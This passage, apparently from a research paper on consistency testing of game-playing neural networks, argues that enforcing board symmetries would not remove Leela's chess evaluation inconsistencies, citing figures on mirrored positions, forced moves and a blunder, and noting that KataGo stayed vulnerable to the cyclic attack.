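In full chess, however, most of these symmetries do not hold. Rotating the board by 180 degrees puts a white pawn that was one step from promotion back on its starting row, and a network invariant to this rotation would have to value both positions equally. Even left-right mirroring is exact only when neither side can castle, because it puts the kings on the wrong file. For this reason, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tests language models on mirrored positions, had to remove castling rights from 349 of its 500 pairs. Swapping the two sides'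 positions is a symmetry of the whole game, and Leela already handles it well, with its evaluation changing by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions from master games.

Enforcing symmetry would also leave Leela's other inconsistencies in place. When a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation, but Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of the positions. In another game, Leela recommended a blunder that cut its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. An equivariant network could make the same blunder in every orientation, and comparing orientations would no longer reveal it. Averaging over the board's symmetries did not protect KataGo from the cyclic attack either.
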